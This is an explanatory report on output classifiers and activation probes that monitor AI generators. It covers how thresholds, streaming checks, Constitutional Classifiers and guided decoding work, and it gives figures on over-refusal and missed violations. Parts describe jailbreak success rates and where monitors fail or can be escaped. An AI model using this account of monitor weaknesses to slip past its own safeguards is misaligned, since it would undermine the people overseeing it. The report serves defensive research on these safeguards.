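# Output classifiers over generators that keep producing flagged content

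## How an output classifier sits over a generator, and why the two disagree

An output classifier is a machine-learning model that checks the text or images another AI model, the generator, produces in response to a user's request. The classifier scores each output against a content policy, the written rules on what the product may show, and a high enough score can keep the output from reaching the user. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer or run such classifiers around their models, and smaller developers publish others that anyone can download.

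Companies usually train the two models separately, and the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable output is rarely the same in both. The generator therefore keeps producing content that the classifier flags, sometimes rightly and sometimes not. Users see an answer that stops halfway, a notice where a picture should be, or a reply from a weaker model than the one they chose. In this report, "the mismatch" means the gap between what the generator tends to produce and what the classifier accepts.

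### The path of one request

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how toxic a garden pesticide is. An input classifier may check the question first. The question is harmless, so it goes through, and the generator writes its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time.

The output classifier reads that answer, usually with the prompt for context, and returns a score between 0 and 1. Some classifiers return several scores. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a classifier for reviewing logged conversations that gives 14 scores, one for each category of harm in its policy.

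Whoever runs the product picks a threshold, and a classifier score above it counts as a flag. Under Google's *Safety settings*, developers who use the Gemini models can choose among four levels for each category, from no filter to blocking anything with even a low probability of being unsafe. This filter measures only how likely the content is to be unsafe, not how severe the harm would be. Google gives the example that "The robot punched me" might score higher than "The robot slashed me up", although a reader may well find the slashing worse.

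If the score stays under the threshold, the user gets the answer. Otherwise, the operator can block the answer, discard it and sample another (regeneration), or pass the request to a less capable model (fallback). The operator can also leave the decision to someone else. OpenAI, for example, supplies moderation scores alongside a generated answer and tells developers to treat them as signals for their own policy.

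Chat products complicate output classification because they show text as it is generated. One option is to delay the text. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes doing this for a user who may be violating policy while further checks run, and if the check fails, the user sees no text. Another option is streaming classification, in which the classifier scores the answer while the generator is still writing it, as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers do. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) presents a streaming classifier that fires when a single token scores at least 0.975 or when two tokens in a row reach 0.70. The higher threshold is meant to catch short, blunt answers to harmful requests, and the lower one is meant to catch answers that become harmful gradually.

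A streaming classifier has to judge unfinished sentences. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a passage about preventing overdoses, which a classifier may cut off at "how to overdose", before the prevention advice appears.

### Blocks and refusals

The generator can also decline by itself, because its developer trained it to turn down certain requests. This looks much like a block to the user, but the software receives a different result. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, when a streaming classifier intervenes, the response ends with the stop reason "refusal", even though the model itself did not refuse. A refusal that the model writes comes back as ordinary text. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), on the safeguards for its model Astra, likewise treats trained refusals and system-level classifiers as separate layers.

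The fix depends on whether the classifier blocked the answer or the generator refused to give one. Raising the classifier's threshold can remove a block but not a refusal. Training the generator to refuse less removes the refusal, but the classifier may then block the new answer. The term over-refusal, which means declining a request that the policy allows, covers both cases, so a count of over-refusals alone isn't enough to tell which layer is at fault. OpenAI also warns that a refusal can itself trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful content it is declining to provide.

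### Why the two models learn different things

The generator and the classifier learn from different data. A generator learns from an enormous body of text or images, then from further training on how to respond. A classifier learns from a much smaller set of labelled examples, often written by other models. Lenin and colleagues trained the first version of their classifier on 478,532 responses from a pool of generators, some with reduced safety training so that they would comply with harmful requests. Using several generators kept the classifier from relying on one model's writing style, but it also means the classifier may have seen few or no responses from the generator it will monitor.

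The classifier's training labels are another source of disagreement. A classifier is trained on examples that someone has judged under a policy, not on the policy itself, and *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) notes that human and model-assisted labelling both introduce errors. A jury of language models labelled the data for Iris Content Guard, and it agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 83% of responses. When Ovalle and colleagues examined public benchmarks, two model judges agreed that 16.2% of the response labels conflicted with the Iris policy. Much of that conflict reflects different policies rather than careless labelling, but a classifier trained on those labels would learn the other policies.

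Image classifiers have had the same problem. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes how the company first labelled its classifier's training images by running a text filter over the prompts used to generate them. Prompts that the filter flagged as unsafe could still produce safe images, and the mislabelled images made the classifier worse until OpenAI cleaned the data.

The training objectives also differ, and this may be the most fundamental difference. A generator has to produce a whole answer, while a classifier only has to separate two sets of examples and can use any cue that does so. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety Reconstructed* that guard models learn shortcuts because their training concentrates on a single verdict token and nothing forces them to account for the rest of the text. On harmless prompts with alarming words, such as "how to kill a mosquito",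 the guard model WildGuard was right 77% of the time, Llama Guard 3 about 95%, and the small model Granite Guardian 2B 28%.

Lenin and colleagues found an equivalent shortcut in classifying outputs rather than prompts. Of the 144,721 unsafe answers in their first training set, all but 3,122 were harmful from the first token, so a classifier could do well by judging the question without reading the answer. To test for this, they gave the classifier pairs of answers to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe. It got 13.9% of the pairs right, which shows that a model can do well in training without learning the intended task. They then retrained it on answers designed to stop it from using the shortcut.

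Finally, the classifier and the generator change at different times. Anthropic updated the biology classifier for Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on its own platform on August 6, 2026, with the Amazon, Google and Microsoft platforms to follow. In the meantime, the same generator could run under different classifiers depending on where a customer bought it. OpenAI plans to upgrade its moderation model continuously and warns developers that they may need to recalibrate any policy that uses its scores.

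### Drift, and the two sources of mismatch

A generator can drift, meaning that its output moves toward flagged content without anyone asking for it, even though the generator's weights haven't changed. OpenAI found that an early version of DALL·E 3 occasionally produced a suggestive image when asked for a person enjoying a picnic in the park, with snacks on a checkered blanket. Lenin and colleagues describe a similar case in text, where an answer to a question about a pesticide turns, several paragraphs in, into a route for synthesising it.

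In the pesticide case, the generator's answer does violate the policy, and the classifier correctly flags it. A more accurate classifier would change nothing for that user, since it would block the same answer.

The policy allows the overdose-prevention text, however, so the classifier has raised a false flag. Some false flags fall on legitimate treatments of a sensitive topic, such as a defensive explanation of how a software exploit works. Others come from a single word used innocently, such as "coke" for the drink or "shoot" for taking photographs, which Lenin and colleagues mention. A streaming classifier can also flag an answer at its first token because of the question, whatever the answer goes on to say. Retraining the generator to avoid false flags would teach it to withhold content that the policy permits.

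When careful annotators disagree about an answer, the policy may not settle whether the generator or the classifier was at fault for the flag. Developers also accept some false flags deliberately. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, call that model's safeguards "deliberately conservative" and accept that benign technical work will sometimes trigger them. At launch, Anthropic applied the fallback to every topic related to biology and cybersecurity, so a flag on a routine biology question was correct under the classifier's instructions but false under any rule that forbids only dangerous help.

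### What a flag is worth

Three rates describe how well a classifier performs. The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of policy-breaking answers that it flags. The false positive rate is the share of allowed answers that it flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct. Changing the threshold changes all three, and raising it produces fewer false flags but more misses.

Precision also depends on something outside the classifier, namely how often the generator breaks the policy in the first place. Let $\pi$ be that share, $T$ the true positive rate and $F$ the false positive rate. Then

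$$\text{flag rate} = \pi T + (1-\pi)F, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\pi T}{\pi T + (1-\pi)F}.$$

In a hypothetical case, a generator produces 10,000 answers, 200 of which break the policy, and a classifier flags 95% of those 200 and 0.5% of the rest. The generator then improves until only 5 answers in 10,000 break the policy, while the classifier stays the same.

| | 200 violations | 5 violations |
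|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 190 | about 5 |
| False flags | 49 | about 50 |
| All flags | 239 | about 55 |
| Share of flags that are false | about 21% | about 91% |

A better generator produces fewer violations, but the number of false flags hardly changes, so the flag rate falls and a larger share of flags are wrong. No user is worse off than before, but a company can truthfully report a steep fall in blocks while a customer truthfully complains that nearly every block is a mistake. With these error rates, most flags are false when there are fewer than about 52 violations per 10,000 answers.

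The numbers in the first column are realistic. In *Bielik Guard*, Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) ran small Polish-language classifiers on real user prompts. Their own had a precision of 77.65% and a false positive rate of 0.63%. A rival of the same size had a precision of 31.55%, even though its false positive rate was only 4.70%. *Baszta* (2026), a paper on another Polish classifier, reports that Bielik Guard flagged 2.83% of that traffic and that a third model, Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, had a precision of 11.4%. Some of the third model's apparent errors may be differences of policy, since it covers categories that the Polish scheme leaves out. These figures are for user prompts, but the same arithmetic applies to model outputs.

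A score from a balanced test set is therefore a poor guide to what users will encounter, so *SITO* (2026), an audit of a commercial moderation service, recalculates precision for traffic in which 1%, 5% or 10% of cases are harmful.

The worked example assumes that the classifier's error rates stay constant as the generator improves, but they may change. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports a test in which prompts designed to elicit forbidden images were run through two modes of the image generator. In instant mode, 22.0% of the images broke the policy, and the check on finished images caught 87.3% of those. In thinking mode, where the model had been trained to turn such requests into safe ones, only 6.7% broke the policy, and the check caught 76.9% of those. Perhaps the blatant violations disappear first, leaving subtle ones that are harder to detect. The test measured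 only how well the check caught violating images, so it doesn't show whether the rate of false flags changed.

An operator can raise the threshold as the generator gets better, but only up to a point, because the classifier then misses more harmful content. When Wróbel and colleagues corrected an over-sensitive threshold for crime in their smaller model, its false positive rate on real prompts fell from 1.20% to 0.63%, but its recall on a test set made up almost entirely of crime-related prompts dropped from 70.2% to 55.7%. Some classifiers produce scores that leave little room to adjust the threshold. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) examines a guard that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and 99.8% of the guard's scores were at zero or one. When held to a false positive rate of 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall.

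### Three positions on the remedy

One camp would keep the separate classifier and make it more accurate, arguing that a check which doesn't share the generator's training is less likely to share its failures. Another would use the classifier earlier, to steer the generator as it writes. OpenAI did something similar when it resubmitted flagged DALL·E 3 prompts with a setting that pushed the new image away from whatever had triggered the flag. A third would train the generator to follow the policy unaided, so that a classifier has little left to catch. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* describes a method with this aim.

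## The case for a separate classifier

Supporters of a separate classifier accept that it will sometimes disagree with the generator, because they think a second model offers the operator several benefits that a better generator would not.

The most practical advantage of a separate classifier is that developers can change it without changing the generator. Retraining a large generator is slow and expensive, and a change meant to improve its answers on chemistry may worsen its answers on something else. If a classifier blocks too many pharmacology questions, its developer can add pharmacology examples and retrain it without affecting what the generator writes. The developer can also test the classifier alone by running the same labelled answers through each new version. Unlike a generator trained to refuse, a classifier has an adjustable threshold, which the developer can set last, once it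 is clear how many false flags are acceptable in the product.

The other argument is that a separate classifier can catch the generator's errors. Suppose the generator gives a forbidden answer to a share $g$ of harmful requests, and the classifier misses a share $m$ of those answers. Users then receive forbidden answers to a share $g \times m$ of harmful requests. If $g$ and $m are both 10%, that share is 1%. But this requires the classifier to catch 90% of the forbidden answers that this particular generator produces. If both models had the same weaknesses, the classifier would miss many of those answers and add little besides false flags.

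### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed published account of such a system. It describes a pair of classifiers meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards. The classifiers cover only information that would help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

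The developers begin by writing a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content they forbid and allow. For chemical weapons, the forbidden list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, and the allowed list includes explaining high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. The allowed list matters for the mismatch because a classifier that saw only forbidden chemistry might learn to flag chemistry in general. Sharma and colleagues call the allowed list essential for limiting over-refusals.

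Next, a language model without the usual safety training writes requests in every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any accidental refusals. The developers make more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also add harmless requests from contractors. When the policy changes, they can edit the list and run the process again.

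They then train two classifiers on the result. The input classifier reads the prompt. The output classifier reads the answer and, after every token, estimates the probability that the whole answer will turn out to be harmful. It is itself a language model, with a small extra layer that turns its internal state into that probability. For an answer of $T$ tokens with label $y$ (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), training minimises

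$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{next token}} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \text{BCE}(y, p_t),$$

where $p_t$ is the estimate after token $t$ and BCE, binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the label. The other term keeps the classifier in practice at predicting text, which stabilises training.

During training, Sharma and colleagues gradually replace $p_t$ with the highest estimate so far. This matches how the product works, because the classifier's decision to stop an answer is irreversible, so a single high score has the same effect early in the answer as at the end.

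Finally, the developers choose the thresholds. They tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks without exceeding set limits on false flags. For example, the classifiers could add no more than half a percentage point to the false positive rate on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot use.

The system's history illustrates how freely developers can change a separate classifier. A prototype that Anthropic tuned for robustness refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, too much for any company to release to customers. The developers then expanded the list of allowed content, recalibrated the thresholds and made the training examples more varied. Under the same rules, the improved version had a false positive rate of about 1.74% on production traffic. Another version, covering only chemical weapons,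 raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations, which Anthropic notes was not a statistically significant increase. All the improvements that Sharma and colleagues list were to the classifiers.

The chemical-weapons version cut the success rate of a large set of automated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but it added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

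Testing a classifier alone doesn't test the whole product. During Anthropic's trials with outside testers, a software error let up to 128 tokens through after the output classifier had flagged an answer. The classifier had worked correctly, so no offline test of it would have found the error.

### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a second-generation system that uses much less compute than the first. The old output classifier read the answer without the prompt, so it could miss answers that look harmless alone but are harmful as a reply to a particular question. The developers replaced both the input and output classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt first and then the answer together with the prompt as the generator writes it. This initial change increased compute use by half, because the exchange classifier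 is larger than the old output classifier.

The developers built a two-stage classifier to bring the cost down. A small model reads every exchange and passes the suspicious ones to a larger model, which makes the decision. A flag from the small model only leads to a closer look, so the developers can let it flag freely. The small model costs about a third as much to run as the large one, which reads about 10% of the traffic. If running the large model on all traffic costs 1, the two-stage classifier costs $0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43$, and the small model accounts for 77% of that.

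The obvious next step was to replace the small model with something cheaper, and the developers chose an activation probe. As a generator processes each token, every layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which normally serve only to compute the next token. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results:

$$z_t = W^\top \psi_t + b,$$

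where $\psi_t$ is the list of activations at token $t$. The sum $z_t$ is a logit, a raw score that a standard function converts into a probability. A logit of zero corresponds to 50%, and negative logits to less.

A probe adds almost no computation because the generator has already computed the activations. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of the open model Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for running even the small Gemma 3 4B as a separate classifier. An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that linear probes performed about as well as a dedicated classifier 2% of the generator's size.

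In the final system, the probe scores every exchange as the generator writes. When its score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier that Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, and the system combines the two logits:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}.$$

Suppose the probe gives a logit of 2 (a probability of 88%) and the classifier gives −3 (5%). The combined logit is −0.25 (44%), so a system with a 50% threshold would let the answer continue despite the probe's high score. If the classifier's logit were −2 instead, the combined logit would be 0.2 (55%) and the system would block the answer.

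Anthropic ran this system for a month on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the full system flagged 0.05%, so about 99% of the escalated traffic passed the second check. Because the probe uses almost no compute and the large model checks only 5.5% of traffic, the total compute is about 0.055 of what the large model would use to check everything. This is roughly an eighth of 0.43, consistent with the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report.

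Their comparison of all four systems gives these figures:

| System | What reads the exchange | Compute (last generation = 100) | Production requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | One model reading prompt and answer | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifier | Small model, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
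| Production system | Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The rate at which outside testers found serious weaknesses fell from 0.0187 to 0.0051 per thousand attempts between the first system and the last.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports a headline drop of 87% in the share of requests flagged, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But its table also shows that Anthropic's rebuilt version of the old system flagged 0.073%, which makes the drop about a third. The two intermediate systems flagged less than the final one did. The systems guarded different Claude models, so small differences between the rates may mean little, and the rates include correct flags as well as false ones. Still, the move to a probe seems to have reduced compute and increased robustness without reducing flags.

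The large drop in the table coincides with the switch to the exchange classifier, which flagged about half as much traffic as the system it replaced. Both had thresholds set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. Reading the prompt may help the classifier clear some cases that look bad out of context, although the change of generator could also explain part of the drop.

Google has adopted a related design for prompts. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) pairs a probe with a language model to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe classifies a prompt alone when its score is very low or very high, and the language model classifies the rest. Using the language model on about 8% of prompts gave a lower error rate than either method alone, although the margins of error were wide. One version of the pair cost about a fiftieth as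 much as running the language model on every prompt.

Anthropic's design checks every flag from the probe a second time, but Google's skips that check when the probe's score is very high, so a confident false flag stands. How often that happens depends largely on whether the scores reflect real uncertainty. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* found that they can. When its fast classifier referred the least confident half of cases onward, its error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%.

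### Judging an unfinished answer

A streaming classifier has to judge text whose ending doesn't exist yet, but its training labels usually describe the finished answer. Cunningham and colleagues explain the difficulty with two answers that share a harmless opening. Answer A goes on to give forbidden instructions, and answer B stays harmless. At the end of the opening, the classifier has read the same words in both cases, so it has to give the same probability $p$. Since A's label is 1 and B's is 0, the combined penalty at that point is

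$$-\log p - \log(1-p),$$

which is smallest at $p = 0.5$. Training therefore pushes the classifier to treat an innocent opening as an even bet.

The remedy is to weight some parts of the answer more heavily than others. The softmax-weighted loss gives each position a weight that depends on the classifier's own logit there:

$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_s \exp(\bar z_s/\tau)}, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\,\text{BCE}(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)).$$

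Here $\bar z_t$ is a smoothed logit, $\sigma$ turns it into a probability, and $\tau$, which Anthropic set to 1, controls how sharply the weights favour high scores.

In a simplified example, each answer has two positions, the opening and the ending. The probe gives answer A, which is labeled "harmful", a logit of −4 at the opening, meaning "almost certainly harmless", and 3 at the ending. With equal weights, the opening would add about 2.0 to the loss because its logit contradicts the label. With softmax weights, the opening gets less than 0.1% of the weight and adds about 0.004, so the probe is barely penalized for scoring a harmless opening as harmless.

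Suppose the probe mistakenly gives the harmless ending of answer B a logit of 3. That position takes 99.9% of the weight and produces a loss of about 3.0. Low scores before the harm begins therefore add little to the loss, while any confident alarm in a harmless answer adds a lot, which is right for a system in which one flag ends the answer.

Smoothing reduces the effect of isolated spikes. During training, $\bar z_t$ is the average logit over the last 16 tokens. If one word such as "overdose" scores 8 and the 15 tokens before it score −2, the average is about −1.4, which is still on the harmless side. In use, the system keeps a running average that favours recent tokens, which takes less memory. Smoothing also slows the response, since harm has to persist for several tokens before the average rises. Cunningham and colleagues found that much longer windows made the probe worse.

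At thresholds that flagged 0.1% of WildChat, the probe missed the fewest attacks with both techniques and the most with neither. The combination also beat the highest-score-so-far method from the first generation.

#### Labelling the parts

Another solution is to label parts of an answer separately. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, divided long sessions with an AI agent into chunks, each holding one request, action or explanation. They had a language model answer a fixed series of policy questions about each chunk, and left the chunk unlabelled if the answers were inconclusive. They then trained a probe on more than a million labelled chunks. It was better at locating harm within a session than probes trained on one label per session, but worse at detecting whether a session contained any harm.

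When a user asks for something harmful and the generator declines, a probe that flags the whole session would block the refusal too, while one that scores each part can give the refusal a lower score. At a setting meant to flag no more than 5% of harmless sessions, the new probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a large language model reading the text. Running on a separate graphics processor, the new probe reduced the generator's output speed by only 0.6% with 64 users at once.

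Other developers label the point at which an answer turns harmful. According to Lenin and colleagues, the developers of Qwen3Guard-Stream, an open classifier, found this point by sampling continuations from every partial answer and having a model judge them. Lenin and colleagues avoided this search for their own classifier by generating answers with the turning point built in.

#### Forecasting the ending

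Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, argue that a classifier should estimate where the answer is going. Their example is the fragment "To build a bomb, first you must". It contains no instructions yet, so a classifier trained to find the turning point may pass it, although most continuations would be harmful. Their classifier, StreamGuard, instead learns to predict the expected harm of the likely endings. For each partial answer $y_{\le t}$ to a prompt $x$, they had other models write $M$ endings, scored each completed answer with an existing safety classifier $\mathcal{O}$, and used the average as the training target:

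$$\hat v_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathcal{O}\big(x,\; y_{\le t} \,\Vert\, \tilde y^{(m)}\big).$$

In the main version, $M$ is 16, with four endings from each of four models. If 12 of the 16 endings score 1 and the rest score 0, the target is 0.75, whatever happened in the original answer.

StreamGuard's method resembles ordinary training, which also pushes $p$ toward the share of continuations that turn harmful. That is where the 0.5 in the earlier example came from. But ordinary training uses the share in the training set, where developers deliberately include many harmful answers. StreamGuard samples its endings from working models, so its targets should be more realistic.

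On 813 harmful answers, the largest StreamGuard model intervened by the end of the first harmful sentence 92.6% of the time, compared with 89.9% for the Qwen classifier of the same size, and it missed 4.9% of the answers instead of 7.9%. Forecasting caught more violations and caught them earlier, but it hardly reduced false flags, where the classifier is at fault. On harmless answers that share vocabulary with harmful ones, the two models had nearly equal false-flag rates of 4.5% and 4.6%, and at the middle size StreamGuard's rate was higher, at 6.0% compared with 4.9%.

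A forecast also depends on which model writes the endings. When Kavumba and colleagues took all the endings from one Llama model, StreamGuard's on-time intervention rate was 93.8% and its false-flag rate was 5.2%. With endings from one Qwen model, the rates were 85.9% and 4.4%. The same opening can be risky from one generator and safe from another, which is a reason to expect problems when a classifier is used with a generator it wasn't built for.

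FreoStream, a classifier Wang and colleagues built with the overdose example in mind, uses forecasting to reduce false flags. A streaming classifier scores each token as usual. When it flags one, a second copy of the same small model, with some added weights, briefly predicts how the answer will continue, reasons about the whole answer, and gives its own verdict. The system blocks the answer only if both verdicts are "unsafe".

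On four sets of harmless requests that sound harmful, with GPT-4o as the generator, the over-refusal rate fell from 28.4% with the original Qwen streaming classifier to 7.2%. Without the second verdict it was 28.7%, so the second verdict accounts for essentially all of the improvement. The second verdict made the system only slightly less safe, with jailbreaks succeeding 12.5% of the time instead of 12.0%. With DeepSeek-R1 as the generator, over-refusal fell from 19.4% to 9.4%, although it was still 24.4% on the hardest of the four sets. These requests were chosen to be difficult, so ordinary users would see far lower rates.

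FreoStream produces its second verdict while the generator keeps writing. The reasoning can take up to 1,024 tokens, so an operator has to either hold back the text until the verdict arrives or risk showing harmful text. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the added delay and scheduling complexity.

#### How often to check

Checking every token also makes a mistake more likely, because one false flag is enough to stop an answer. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless passages. If errors are independent, a long session with 200 such passages has about a 2% chance of at least one false flag ($1 - 0.9999^{200}$).

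As a compromise, the classifier in *SentGuard* (2026) checks less often, at the end of each sentence, when it can classify a complete thought and still stop the rest of the answer. The classifier in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* also checks each sentence, and it interrupted 95.0% of harmful answers. However, its developers chose its threshold for early interception, and a stricter limit on false flags would lower that figure.

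Live video has the same problem. Runway, a video company, used to check a finished video before showing it, which is impossible when the user watches the video as the model generates it. *Moderation in Real Time* (McDowell, 2026) describes a system the company has designed and tested for live video. The system checks the user's input first, then sends frames from the stream to a classifier that takes less than half a second on average, and halts the stream if the classifier finds a violation. Finally, it checks the whole video before the user can download or share it, because a frame that looks fine alone may not be fine in context. In tests, the input check blocked most of the problematic content, but borderline inputs sometimes let prohibited content appear briefly before the stream stopped.

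### Do the models really make different errors?

The argument from independent errors is the hardest part of the case to check. Sharma and colleagues come closest to testing it. On a sample of prompts from people trying to break the system, a generator without safety training gave a harmful answer about 16% of the time. Safety training reduced this to 14%, adding an input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. The input classifier therefore stopped about six out of seven attacks that got past the generator, and the output classifier stopped three quarters of the rest. The classifiers clearly add something, but to show that their errors are independent of the generator's, one would also need to know how often they catch the attacks that the generator resists by itself.

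Cunningham and colleagues compared the errors of different checks, and their result complicates the simplest argument for a separate classifier. Two external classifiers, each with its own weights, tended to rank the same attacks as dangerous or harmless. The probe's rankings matched the small external classifier's less closely, and combining those two worked better than combining both external classifiers, while using less compute. Yet the probe is the least separate of the checks, since it runs on the generator's activations. All three were trained on much the same data. The benefit seems to have come from the probe reading activations instead of text, so a company that adds another text classifier trained on the same examples shouldn't expect its errors to be very independent of the first classifier's.

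Independence can also make over-refusal worse. Suppose two checks with fully independent errors each miss 10% of violations and wrongly flag 1% of allowed answers.

| Rule | Violations missed | Allowed answers blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One check alone | 10% | 1% |
| Block if either check flags | 1% | 1.99% |
| Block only if both checks flag | 19% | 0.01% |

A generator that can refuse and a classifier that can block follow the "either" rule. Each turns away some harmless requests, and the less their mistakes overlap, the more harmless requests the product turns away. FreoStream follows the "both" rule, which explains why its over-refusal fell so far. In practice it lost much less safety than the table suggests, presumably because its two verdicts usually agree about real violations. Anthropic's weighted score is a compromise between the two rules. For the mismatch, how the operator combines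 the checks matters as much as each check's accuracy.

Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged more benign scientific requests than the external classifiers did, though they give no figure. In computer security, Alfano and colleagues' probe flagged 0.56% of 3,217 harmless coding sessions, or about 18, while Kimi K3 flagged one. The comparison is imperfect, because Kimi K3 judged whole sessions and the probe judged every token. On single harmless questions about security, the probe still flagged more, 5.7% compared with Kimi K3's 2.9%, and it caught only slightly more of the harmful ones. This may be because a generator's activations reflect the topic of a conversation more strongly than its purpose. A second stage corrects many of these mistakes, but in Anthropic's system the probe still supplies more than half of the final score. A low average false-positive rate over all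 traffic can therefore hide a much higher one among chemists or security engineers.

Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. One common design, which averages evidence across the whole text, produced too many false positives on long prompts. Replacing the average with the highest token score helped.

A probe takes the least compute and complements the other checks best, but it is also the hardest to maintain separately from the generator. A text classifier can guard any generator that produces text, while a probe fits only the model whose activations it was trained to read. Kavumba and colleagues point out that this ties it to a particular architecture and even a particular version. A company that updates its generator may therefore have to retrain the probe and reset its threshold. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under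 Backbone Updates* (2026) examines what can go wrong if it doesn't.

There is also a theoretical objection to a separate classifier. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves under cryptographic assumptions that, for some specially constructed generators, no filter much faster than the generator can recognise every harmful prompt, and that harmful outputs can escape even a filter with more computing power than the generator.

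The more ordinary limit is that even a perfect classifier could only block the answer, as in the pesticide example. Cunningham and colleagues suggest, as future work, feeding the classifier's signals into the generator's sampling, which would let the classifier influence an answer before there is anything to block.

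## The case for steering the generator as it writes

A classifier that blocks a finished answer discards all the computation used to write it and leaves the user with nothing. Supporters of guided decoding would use the classifier's signal earlier, while the generator is still writing. A generator picks each token according to the probabilities of the candidates. Guided decoding changes those probabilities during sampling, without changing the generator's weights, so that the answer is less likely to be flagged. In the pesticide example, the generator would still explain how toxic the product is but leave out the synthesis route, so the user would get a useful answer.

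### What ideal guidance would do

Let $p(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the generator gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and let $a(y)$ be 1 if the classifier accepts that answer and 0 if it flags it. The accepted answers then follow the distribution

$$p(y\mid x,\text{accepted}) = \frac{p(y\mid x)\,a(y)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x)=\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,a(y).$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the chance that an answer to this prompt passes. The formula removes the flagged answers and scales up the probabilities of the rest, keeping their ratios the same.

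Regeneration, in which the operator samples until an answer passes, produces exactly this distribution. It takes $1/Z(x)$ tries on average, which is two if half the answers pass and 50 if one in 50 does.

Ideal guidance gets there in one try. Let $V(y_{\le t})$ be the chance that the generator, having written the first $t$ tokens, will go on to complete an answer that the classifier accepts. By Bayes' rule, the next token should have the probability

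$$q(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) = p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\,\frac{V(y_{\le t})}{V(y_{<t})}.$$

This rule multiplies each candidate's probability by the chance of acceptance if the generator chooses it, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Over a whole answer, each $V$ in a numerator cancels the same $V$ in the next denominator. This leaves the last value, $a(y)$, divided by the starting value, $Z(x)$, which gives the formula for accepted answers.

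Suppose the generator is choosing between two tokens.

| | Token A | Token B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probability | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Chance of acceptance | 0.2 | 0.9 | |
| Product | 0.12 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Guided probability | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |

The sum of the products is $Z = 0.48$, so regeneration would need about 2.1 tries. Ideal guidance doesn't ban token A, because a quarter of the acceptable answers begin with it. If the generator picks A, guidance steers the later tokens toward one of those answers.

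Even ideal guidance reproduces every mistake the classifier makes. Suppose the classifier flags 52 of 100 answers and accepts 48, including two harmful ones it missed. If the operator blocks the flagged answers, users see two harmful answers per 100 requests. With regeneration or ideal guidance, all 100 requests get answers of the accepted kind, of which two in 48 are harmful, so users see about 4.2 harmful answers.

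False flags also do damage when the classifier guides the generator, but the damage is harder to notice. If the classifier wrongly flags advice on preventing overdoses, the generator will avoid giving it. The flag rate falls to zero, and neither the user nor the operator sees that anything is missing.

### Estimating the chance of acceptance

Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025) start from the same rule in *TRACE Back from the Future* and explain why nobody can apply it exactly. Computing $V$ means adding up the probabilities of every possible continuation, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion possibilities for the next two tokens alone. Every practical method therefore estimates $V$ or replaces it with something easier to compute.

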